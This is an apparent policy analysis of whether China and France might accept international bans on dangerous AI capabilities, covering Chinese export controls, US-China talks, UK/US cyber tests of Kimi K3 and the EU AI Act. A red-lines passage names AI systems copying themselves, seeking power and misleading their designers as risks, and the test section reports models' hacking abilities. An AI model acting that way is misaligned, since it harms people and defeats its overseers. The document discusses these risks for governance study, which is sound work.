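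MiniMax, a Chinese developer listed in Hong Kong, told the stock exchange there on 23 October that it had completed the registration for the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models, according to Token Runner. A day earlier, the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian wrote that both DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then published and licensed models. The evidence for DeepSeek is weaker because it rests on that account. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters' questions (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*).

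Some English coverage made the registrations sound like permits. In Stan's translation, the companies obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights", but in the original Chinese they completed the formalities and then the releases. Registration is a duty to inform the ministry, not a licence. In both cases the procedure was completed within a week and did not stop the company, but this doesn't show that officials examined the models and found them safe.

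### One model and three ways of sending it abroad

Suppose a Chinese company has trained but not yet published a model with 2.5 trillion parameters. The company used no core or important data and did not design the model for hacking. The model is still a restricted technology, regardless of how it ranks, because it exceeds the parameter threshold.

The company could first sell access to a hosted version through a programming interface (API), which would not require an export licence. The spokesperson said API access, apps, websites and online software services built on restricted models fall outside the controls, because the controls apply only when the technology itself moves from China to another country. Foreign customers using an API receive only the model's answers, and the weights stay where they are.

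If the company published the weights, it would be exporting a restricted technology and would need a licence, which it could expect to receive automatically. During the interim period, it would register the release. Once the weights were public, the exemption for technology in the public domain would apply, and the draft would not stop foreigners from copying the model further.

The draft is strictest about installing the model on a foreign customer's own servers, which also counts as an export. The spokesperson listed no general facilitation for such installations, so the company would have to apply for an ordinary licence, which officials could refuse. The company might get an automatic licence if it put the model on its own cloud servers abroad, because the ministry considers that arrangement easier to control.

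The second and third results seem inconsistent. Publishing a model gives it permanently to everyone, including the foreign bank in the third case, while installing it for that bank gives it to one identifiable organisation under a contract. A policy designed mainly to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them would restrict publication much more tightly. Under the draft, the bank could wait for the company to publish the model and then download it.

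The rules make more sense as industrial policy. A private transfer can give a valuable technology to one foreign competitor, and Chinese companies get only the payment in return. Open release gives the technology to Chinese developers too, and brings China the influence and goodwill its leaders want from open models. API sales earn money abroad while the weights stay in China. The American order against Anthropic in June did nearly the opposite by cutting off hosted access, which China's draft does not restrict.

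### Whether publishing a model that can write malware would be a prohibited export

The terms for open release help only with restricted technologies. If an open model counted as technology for generating malicious code, which is prohibited, its developer could not lawfully publish it. Prohibited technologies cannot get any licence, including an automatic one, and the public-domain exemption covers only technology that is already public.

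There is a reasonable case for applying the ban. Anyone who downloads the weights can get the model to do anything it is capable of, including things its developer trained it to refuse. The spokesperson expressed fear that non-state groups would obtain the technology, and open release would make it available to all of them at once.

But almost any model that is good at programming can write some malware. Read literally, the malware entry would stop Chinese companies from publishing most of their strong general models, and the promise of automatic licences for open release would have little effect. It would also contradict the spokesperson's assurance that the vast majority of AI technologies could still leave China freely. The draft has separate entries for large models, which suggests that the malware entry is meant for systems built specifically to write malware. And since vulnerability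 discovery is only restricted, the drafters evidently accept that some AI with hacking skills may be exported under licence.

Publishing a general-purpose model that can write malware would therefore probably not count as a prohibited export. Publishing a model fine-tuned to produce malware probably would, as would an agent that writes malicious code and rewrites it whenever antivirus software detects it.

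It is hard to tell whether the list covers a general model that is as good at hacking as Mythos but was not built only for that. The spokesperson said that most of the listed technologies have specific technical indicators, but gave none for malware. The spokesperson also did not address models that can generate malicious code but normally refuse to. During the registration period, companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, and a company that wants to publish its model has a strong incentive to describe it as general.

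A separate Export Control Law covers technologies with both civilian and military uses and overlaps only partly with the catalogue regime, according to *AI 企业出海（三）*, a guide by Liu, Jiang and colleagues at the law firm Han Kun (刘, 蒋, 2026). Officials might be able to use that law to stop the release of a model with strong hacking abilities even if the catalogue entry did not cover it.

Negotiators of any international ban on models that can carry out serious cyberattacks would also have to specify how much ability is too much, and whether training a model to refuse such requests makes any difference if users can remove that training. Beijing has gone further than most governments by putting the dangerous ability on an official list, but it has not publicly answered either question.

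### Why an export ban is not a capability prohibition

Unlike a capability prohibition, China's draft covers only what leaves the country. Yuyuan Tantian notes approvingly that the government is managing the export of a technology, not the technology itself. Under the draft, a Chinese company could develop a system that mutates malicious code, keep it, and supply it to customers in China, unless another law forbade it.

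Some of the prohibited entries make sense only if someone in China is expected to build such systems. The draft would, for example, keep high-performance agents for defence and core government work inside the country. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report on the draft, the hacking abilities of models like Mythos have worried Beijing and also led Chinese companies to try to develop their own. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, has publicly called for a Chinese Mythos.

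A company can sell a closed model only at home, but it cannot easily keep foreigners from downloading weights it posts on a public website. A ban on exporting weights is therefore close to a ban on publishing them. If Beijing wanted to stop the open release of a particular class of models, it could do so largely through export law, and closed Chinese laboratories could carry on as before.

Technologies can also be listed for reasons other than danger. The prohibited entries include technology for producing solar panels with perovskite, a promising new material, and Chinese companies lead the world in this field. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes the trade scholar Cui Fan as saying that regular updates to the list stop China's advanced technologies from being "cherry-picked" by foreigners. Cui also complained that some countries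 restrict China's research while forcing it to transfer technology. Rong goes further, describing the controls as a bargaining chip for China in international negotiations on AI.

Officially, the revision is routine and not aimed at any particular country. But the spokesperson promised extra help with some technology exports to members of China's new World AI Cooperation Organization, so a country's access to Chinese AI could depend partly on whether it has joined.

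Security and competition probably both shaped the list, with security mattering most in the hacking entries and competition in those on chips and computing clusters. A government concerned only with staying ahead would be unlikely to release its best models under automatic licences, since American laboratories can download them too. It would also have less reason to single out malware generation, where Chinese companies have no obvious export business to protect. The spokesperson spoke of keeping AI "always under human control", the phrase Xi had used in July, and of preventing misuse and uncontrolled spread.

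The draft is good evidence that Beijing does not object in principle to defining AI technologies by what they can do and attaching legal consequences to those definitions. It would also give the ministry a way to stop a release. Officials would learn of a large open model before its publication, and could block it simply by ending automatic licensing for models of that kind or moving an entry from the restricted list to the prohibited one. The spokesperson said that the ministries would keep adjusting the catalogue, which they have revised several times since 2001. As the columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the flow of models, though it is not doing so now.

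The draft is much weaker evidence that Beijing would use this power because other countries asked it to. It lets companies keep publishing the largest Chinese models, leaves decisions about later restrictions to Beijing, and does not require any Chinese laboratory to stop developing anything. A government can write such rules and still refuse to let foreigners inspect its laboratories or set the thresholds.

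If China did sign an agreement, it could implement part of it through the catalogue. The opening principles of the ministry's 2023 edition, *中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录* (商务部, 2023), allow a ban on exporting a technology when a treaty that China has joined requires one. An international limit on publishing certain models could enter Chinese law this way, but a limit on building them could not, because the catalogue does not cover technology that stays in China.

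## What China has accepted and refused in talks on dangerous AI

Beijing alone decides what goes into its export catalogue. An international prohibition would require it to accept a limit that foreigners helped write, and so far it has accepted very few such limits. In the table, "private" means people or companies signed a text without committing the state, and "political" means a government made a statement or issued guidance that creates no legal duty.

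| Text or agreement | Date | Status | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' statement on red lines, Beijing | March 2024 | Private | Four capabilities and one behaviour |
| Chinese companies' safety commitments | May and December 2024 | Private | The companies' own conduct |
| Human control of nuclear weapons, with the US | November 2024 | Political | One use |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan | July 2025 | Political | Nothing specific |
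| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | Political | Nothing specific |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2026 | Probably binding on members | No known limit on AI |
| Dialogue and incident channel, with the US | September 2026 | Political | Nothing |
| "Joint guardrails", with the US | November 2026 | Political, spoken only | Unspecified |

### Scientists and companies

The most specific text with Chinese backing is one that no government signed. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on five red lines. According to their consensus statement, no AI system should:

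- be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could cross the other lines.

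The line on power-seeking forbids a behaviour. The other four are close to pure capability prohibitions.

Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, probably China's most eminent computer scientist, signed the statement. Two months later he and two Tsinghua colleagues, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin, joined Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton in writing *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), an article in *Science*. They argued that governments should be ready to halt the development of models with worrying capabilities. Xue has also chaired an official expert committee on AI governance, so officials have surely heard the argument, but they haven't adopted it.

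Chinese companies have made weaker promises. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was the only mainland Chinese company among the 16 that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. This is a kind of capability prohibition, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its risks exceed them.

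That December, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed a separate set of commitments drawn up by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour and be more open about how the models work, but they did not name any level of danger at which they would stop.

### What the government has signed and published

In November 2023, the Chinese government acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm when it joined the United States and more than two dozen other governments in agreeing to the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. It has been more selective about accepting limits. At a meeting in Seoul in September 2024, China declined to endorse a blueprint for military AI that about 60 countries supported. The blueprint included human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

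Only two months later, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments published the commitment. Beijing evidently had no objection to the principle, so it may have disliked the forum or something else in the blueprint. In October 2026, AsiaOne still listed the agreement among the two countries' few joint efforts on the gravest risks. The agreement is a modest prohibition on use, and neither country can check that the other is complying. Either may build any military AI it likes and connect it to its early-warning systems, provided that a person decides whether to launch.

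China's fullest official account of AI dangers is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee and other bodies published in September 2025 under the guidance of the internet regulator. It is technical guidance, not law. Version 2.0 adds preventing loss of control to the framework's principles and describes a possible future in which AI systems gather resources, copy themselves and compete with humans for control. It also warns that AI could spread the knowledge needed to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The commerce ministry did not mention this danger when it explained the AI entries in its draft export controls.

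The framework identifies two problems with open source. Flaws in a published base model pass into everything developers build on it, and criminals can more easily turn an open model into a malicious one. It mostly recommends better testing, monitoring and security in the open-source community, and does not conclude that anyone should stop publishing models.

Premier Li Qiang had presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan two months earlier, at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai. The plan calls for risk assessment, shared information about threats and a widely accepted safety framework, but it does not propose banning any capability. It also asks countries to build open-source communities across borders.

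Li also proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at that conference, and its first members signed the founding agreement in July 2026. The agreement is probably the only legally binding item in the table, because agreements that create international organisations normally bind their members. But the organisation aims to help developing countries keep up with the technology, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). A statement issued at the 2026 World AI Conference described open source as a vital route to inclusive AI. If Beijing ever proposed a capability prohibition to the organisation, it would be asking members who joined for access to AI to give up some of that access.

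### The talks with Washington in 2026

American and Chinese officials had already met once to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024, where the Chinese delegation also protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. The present talks stem from Donald Trump's visit to China in May 2026. After the visit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue and said they needed to "promote the development and improve the governance of AI" (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

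China and the US held their first dialogue on AI in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This puts AI on the same agenda as tariffs and investment, which could help negotiators reach a deal that includes technology restrictions. But trade disputes could also disrupt the AI talks.

At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They are almost identical, but the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese State Council writes "AI". CBS News judged in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that there were no major breakthroughs,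 although analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

The incident channel is still mostly a plan. By mid-November neither government had publicly explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent raised a more promising idea in a speech on 10 November, reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), when he said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". A capability prohibition would be unworkable without agreed tests, so this exchange would be useful groundwork even if neither government wanted a prohibition yet.

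Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urged both countries to "guard against safety risks" and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account does not mention guardrails or any agreement on AI.

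The next day Bessent added that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go well beyond the 2024 nuclear agreement. But Xinhua's report of the meeting does not mention it either, and neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Until Beijing confirms the agreement, it is much weaker evidence of what China accepts than the nuclear statement, which both governments published.

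For most of 2026 Washington opposed limits more openly than Beijing did. In Shenzhen Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi asked for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Xi can call for human control without having to accept or refuse a particular prohibition, because the United States has not proposed one.

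### What China objects to

Chinese officials have consistently objected to other countries' restrictions on AI technology. In the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the government opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology. The United States had begun restricting China's access to advanced AI chips a year earlier, and Chinese diplomats often call such measures a blockade.

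They also object to rules made by a small group of countries. The initiative rejected "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". Li Qiang warned in 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. In July 2026 Xi said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", as quoted in Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). An agreement that Washington and its allies drafted and then offered to China for signature would face this objection, whatever it prohibited.

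The remaining complaint concerns developing countries. The 2023 initiative asserts that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI. Xinhua is more aggressive and accuses Western companies with closed models of creating "an oligopoly in which a few companies and nations monopolize AI's benefits and risks". Beijing could use the same argument against a ban on open release, although the news agency's polemic is not a negotiating position.

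These objections are about who writes the rules and who bears the burden, not about the idea of forbidding a capability. A prohibition negotiated at the UN that also bound American laboratories could answer most of them. But China could extend the same objections to almost any proposal, because almost any would burden some countries more than others. Beijing has already dismissed some American warnings about AI as "fearmongering", seeing calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*).

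### Reasons Beijing might accept a prohibition

The Chinese state already controls what people publish online and which AI services may operate, so banning a class of AI systems would not violate its principles. Officials could also easily use Xi's language on development and security to present a ban on a dangerous capability as consistent with existing policy. Webster traces the official habit of pairing the two to Xi's 2014 declaration that each is a condition of the other, and China's main regulation on generative AI commits the state to emphasizing both equally.

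It is harder to say how much weight to put on the loss-of-control language. The wish to keep AI "always under human control" was already in the 2023 initiative, before the incidents of 2026, so its reappearance in Shenzhen isn't a sign of new alarm. Webster also points out that "control" in Chinese politics can mean more than keeping an AI system from going rogue, although he thinks Xi would want that too. The phrase might refer just as much to the state's control over society.

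The fear of cyberattack is more concrete. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on the dangers of AI. According to Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (2026), the essay put threats to social stability from deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" first and cyber threats second, and did not mention human extinction. Earlier that month Calif, a small Californian security company, had shown how it could simulate a major breach of WeChat, the app on which much of daily life in China depends. Calif says Tencent, WeChat's owner, has since dealt with the flaw.

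A ban on AI that can carry out major cyberattacks by itself would address one of Chen's existing worries. Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, thinks China could decide on its own that some models are too dangerous to release, especially in open form. He told Shen (2026) that China "may make the same calculation as the US" as open models approach the cyber and biological risks of Anthropic's Mythos.

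### Webster's triggers and the tests of Kimi K3

Drawing on a year of conversations with Chinese and foreign experts, Webster asks which risks might lead Beijing to stop open releases. Webster thinks dissent is unlikely to be one of them, though people often suggest that critics of the Communist Party could use a downloaded model to get around censorship and organise. Anyone trying to reach large numbers of people in China must use platforms that check their identity and watch what they post. Chinese developers also build some political discipline into the weights. A group of dissidents would struggle to assemble the hardware for a top model without attracting attention. And if discontent were widespread enough to overwhelm the police, it would threaten the Party with or without AI.

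If Webster is right, Chen's main worry gives Beijing little reason to restrict weights, because the government already has other ways to control what circulates in China. Webster considers it entirely possible that the other concern, cyberattacks on Chinese interests, would prompt restrictions, though evidently this had not yet happened. He cites a British and American assessment to help explain why.

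The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, after the company launched the model but before it published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests.

The first used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, which runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The model receives a known flaw and has to turn it into a working attack, earning credit for each stage it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of the 24 per cent scored by Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model for hacking. But Kimi K3 never reached the last and most serious stage, running any code on the victim's machine. The leading models reached that stage on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

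The second test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Model | Average step reached (of 32) | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable American models | 28.5 | 6 or 7 in 10 for the best two |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 in 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | not stated |

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 was well behind the frontier but could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once given a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks. The evaluators had turned off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison shows what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them.

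The assessment provides limited evidence for a precise ranking. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited the testers to a small selection of evaluations, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score comes from ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built route for the attack. Still, the gap on the most serious stage, none against about 20, is too large for these limitations to explain.

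Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, four days after the assessment appeared. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed the release, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models*. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 wanted no AI system to be able to carry out seriously costly cyberattacks by itself. Kimi K3 is arguably close to that line, depending on how much damage counts as serious and how often an attack must succeed, so Beijing's decision to allow the release is some evidence of where its own limit lies.

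Beijing's tolerance of open releases may not last, because the large gap between Chinese and American models is only a temporary reason for calm. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that as Chinese models approach the frontier, open releases could spread powerful capabilities that Beijing cannot control. It adds that without reliable tests, some dangerous models will pass and, if released openly, be available everywhere.

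### Reasons it might refuse

The same gap gives Beijing a motive to keep developing its AI. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to face the "type of risk" that American companies are debating. He suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace", according to Thorbecke. Chinese companies also want their own equivalent of Mythos, and FDD (2026), another Washington think tank, reports that Z.ai has already released products with similar capabilities. That comparison is probably generous, given how far GLM-5.2 trailed in the British and American tests.

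The effect of a prohibition on this ambition depends on how it treats existing American systems. Suppose negotiators banned any AI that could reliably take over a machine running Chrome. If the rule required American laboratories to give up the models that can already do this, China would gain, since its rival would lose a weapon that China doesn't have. If the rule banned only new systems, or let old ones remain in trusted hands, it would make the American lead permanent. Beijing might well sign the first version but seems very unlikely to sign the second. Washington seems almost as unlikely to sign the first.

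American chip controls make the bargain harder. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent (AsiaOne). After the meeting, Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that Washington wants both safety talks and a permanent lead.

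Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University, makes this case in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*. Xiao argues that Washington has moved from a concern with AI safety towards "strategic competition and technological control", and that it still talks about safety but increasingly mixes it with national security. Xiao gives the example of distillation (training one model on another's outputs), which Washington now treats as a security threat when Chinese companies do it, although American companies have also done it to one another. Liu Tieyan, president of the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, told Xinhua more generally that "the vitality of technology lies in openness and flow".

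Yao and his co-authors argue that some capabilities are too dangerous for anyone to have. Xiao doubts that the United States would apply a rule against them in good faith. A Chinese official could hold both views, and would then want strict limits that did not depend on American judgement.

### Who would check

China distrusts international inspection but has sometimes accepted it. It ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and has since let international inspectors into its chemical plants many times. In 2021, however, it rejected a World Health Organization plan to investigate the origins of Covid-19 that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. The chemical inspections apply to every member under rules that China helped to negotiate, whereas the Wuhan audits would have singled out China and implied that it was to blame. AI inspections would have to be much more like the chemical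 ones for China to accept them. Even then, inspectors in an AI laboratory might see training methods and weights worth billions of dollars, and Chinese companies would fear that these would reach American competitors.

Open models need much less inspection because once a Chinese company has published its weights, foreign governments can download the model and test it without the Chinese government's permission. A ban on releasing certain capabilities would therefore be fairly easy to verify in China's case, but a ban on building them would be harder to verify because inspectors would have to find out what laboratories were training in private.

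China has more reason to accept a ban on building dangerous systems anywhere than a ban that covers only their release, but a ban on building them would require the inspections that Beijing most distrusts.

Beijing would probably accept a political declaration against a few narrow capabilities, such as designing biological weapons, if the UN negotiated it and the United States also signed. China's framework already warns about that danger, and the declaration would place little burden on Chinese companies. A binding limit on hacking ability looks unlikely while Chinese models trail American ones. Even if they catch up, a limit would be difficult to agree unless the two governments could settle what happens to models that already exceed it.

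## France's campaign against binding rules on foundation models in 2023

Unlike China, France belongs to a union whose other members can outvote it on AI rules. In the last weeks of 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to keep binding duties on the developers of large AI models out of the EU's AI Act. France won some concessions, complained about the duties that remained and then accepted the law. The disputed duties mostly concerned documentation and testing, so the episode is useful evidence of how France might respond to a rule that banned some models outright.

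### How the talks turned to models

The European Commission's first draft of April 2021 regulated AI by its intended use, as the law firm CMS explains. Software for sorting job applicants would carry heavy duties, while a spam filter would carry almost none. This scheme had no obvious category for a model that could do both. France itself circulated draft duties for general-purpose AI in the first half of 2022, while it held the rotating presidency of the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate. After ChatGPT appeared that November, the European Parliament went further, proposing separate rules in June 2023 for "foundation models", large models that companies adapt for many purposes.

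Spain, which held the Council presidency during the final negotiations with Parliament and the Commission, proposed three tiers of rules ahead of a meeting on 24 October 2023. According to European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), all foundation models would face some transparency requirements, "very capable" ones would face more, and a third tier would cover general-purpose systems used on a large scale.

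According to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), a Spanish draft of 7 November added powers for the Commission to investigate developers and demand access to their models. It also required "high-impact" models to undergo red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Fortune (2023) listed milder proposed duties, which were to keep records of how a model was trained, summarise the copyrighted material used and label AI-generated content. None of these proposals prohibited a specific model capability.

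At a technical meeting on 10 November, France, Germany and other large countries asked the Spanish presidency to withdraw its approach to foundation models, and Parliament's representatives walked out. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German MEP, told IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, that as they left he would have given the law at most a 10 per cent chance of passing.

### The joint paper

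On 18 November 2023, the governments of Italy, France and Germany circulated *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, a two-page "non-paper", or informal document for discussion. They argued that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such", because the risks lie in how people apply AI systems. They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and any division of those models into two tiers.

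They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead of binding rules. Every foundation model developer would have to publish a model card, a document covering details such as the model's size, intended use, known limits, and the results of bias studies and security tests. A governance body could help write guidelines and check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first. The EU could introduce them later if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and failed to correct the breaches, but only after a further impact assessment.

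The three governments were therefore willing to make developers disclose something about every foundation model. They disagreed with Spain mainly over who would check the developers' statements. Under the Spanish draft, the Commission could examine a model and order changes, whereas under the joint paper a company would mostly report its own tests.

Thierry Breton, the French commissioner in charge of the AI Act, was unsympathetic. Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* quotes him as saying that "Big Tech and AI startup Mistral do not represent the public interest". Parliament's negotiators also rejected pure self-regulation. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, found that by 1 December the Commission and the Spanish presidency backed two tiers of rules, while France, Germany and Italy still insisted on codes of conduct.

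### Mistral's case and Cédric O

Arthur Mensch, chief executive of Mistral, which was then seven months old, made much the same argument as the three governments, in a statement that Willison (2023) reproduces. He compared a foundation model to an engine, or to the C programming language, which people can use to write malware, though governments ban the malware rather than the language. He saw nothing in the behaviour of language models that justified treating them differently.

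The analogy is weaker than it looks because a programming language doesn't give attackers skills they lack, while a capable model can write the malware itself. Lawmakers who accepted the argument in full would also have to reject almost every capability prohibition. They could still ban systems built specifically to produce malware, which is roughly where China's draft export list seems to draw the line.

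Mensch's best-connected ally was Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until May 2022. O became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023 and advised it on public affairs until February 2024, according to the Assemblée nationale's inquiry record, *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026). In June 2023 he helped organise an open letter in which 150 European companies criticised the draft Act. That October he warned that the Act "could kill Mistral", depending on its final form, according to VentureBeat.

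France's ethics authority had barred O from lobbying his former government colleagues and from owning shares in technology companies, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The restrictions were for three years, according to Digital Watch's *French government under scrutiny for alleged controversial Influence*. In the Senate, Catherine Morin-Desailly accused O and Mistral of influencing the government's position to weaken the law (PYMNTS). Jean-Noël Barrot, then the digital minister, denied the allegations and pointed to the ethics authority's role in preventing conflicts of interest.

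The campaigners have strong evidence of access to the government. President Emmanuel Macron invited Mistral and another start-up, Dust, to dinner at the Élysée, and O and Mensch sat on the prime minister's advisory committee on generative AI. Dust's founder wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen the state announce it the next. But he may not have been talking about the AI Act, and no published document shows that O or Mensch changed the government's mind about it.

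O said under oath in May 2026 that his views had not changed "one iota" and that the provisions he objected to had entered the text only in September 2023. That date is hard to reconcile with Parliament's June proposal or with his open letter. Corporate Europe Observatory's evidence of a reversal is also inconclusive. The group quotes O calling for "more regulation" of AI while he was a minister in 2022, but the remark was general, and he still says he favours strict rules for risky uses.

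### The deal and Macron's complaint

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after about 36 hours of talks. It kept two tiers of binding duties, though Verfassungsblog (2023) called the minimum standards for all models "a tiger too toothless". Corporate Europe Observatory complained that the deal dropped most of the obligations Parliament had wanted, such as checks on fundamental rights.

Macron attacked the deal three days later in Toulouse. Futu News quoted him as saying that Europe could regulate faster and harder than its main competitors, but would then be regulating "something we're no longer producing or inventing". He also feared the EU would have the world's strictest rules on foundation models, and he cited Mistral as a reason for France to lead in AI. Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework 'not a good idea', Macron says* (2023) presented his remarks as a rejection of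 AI regulation in general, but the longer quotation in Futu News is narrower.

The ambassadors of all 27 member states, including France's, approved the AI Act on 2 February 2024, although The European Conservative's *EU's AI Act Slammed As Innovation Killer* had reported strong speculation that Paris would try to derail it. France had limited power to block the law. The Council decides such laws by qualified majority, and blocking one normally takes at least four states with more than 35 per cent of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy together have nearly half the population, but they would have needed a fourth state.

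### What the Act requires of open models

The law creates a class of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes that a model belongs to this class if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. A developer may argue that its model is less dangerous than this figure implies, and the Commission may add a model that falls below the threshold. At the time of the deal, probably only GPT-4 and perhaps one or two others exceeded it.

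| Duty | Closed model, no systemic risk | Open model, no systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documents for regulators and for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk testing and reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

To count as open, a model must have a free licence that lets anyone use, change and pass it on, and its developer must publish the weights and information about its architecture. The exemption is modest, because it mainly removes paperwork and does not cover models that pose systemic risk. Developers of those models must assess and reduce the risks whether or not they publish the weights.

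None of these duties forbids training or publishing a powerful model. Developers above a certain level of training compute must notify the Commission but do not need its permission; O was wrong to tell the inquiry that they must ask for authorisation. The Commission can, however, order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if it finds a serious systemic risk. This is the closest the Act comes to a power to stop dangerous capabilities in general-purpose models, but the Commission has to use it case by case, and it would achieve little against open weights already in circulation.

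The duties apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is headquartered, as the amended text published by Osborne Clarke (2026) confirms. This weakens the French and German complaint that the rules would handicap local firms, since OpenAI would have to comply too. The complaint still has some force, because a young company has fewer lawyers than OpenAI and an American developer can delay a European launch more easily than Mistral can.

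### What the Act bans

The Act's outright prohibitions are in Article 5. The original eight cover:

- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm;
- exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability;
- social scoring;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from profiling;
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images;
- reading emotions at work or in schools, with some exceptions;
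- using biometric data to infer traits such as race or religion;
- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places, with exceptions.

All eight prohibit uses of AI, so they do not ban a model just because it could help someone make a nerve agent. In March 2026 the Commission confirmed that the Act also did not ban systems capable of generating sexual deepfakes or child abuse images, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had caused a scandal by producing nude images of women and minors.

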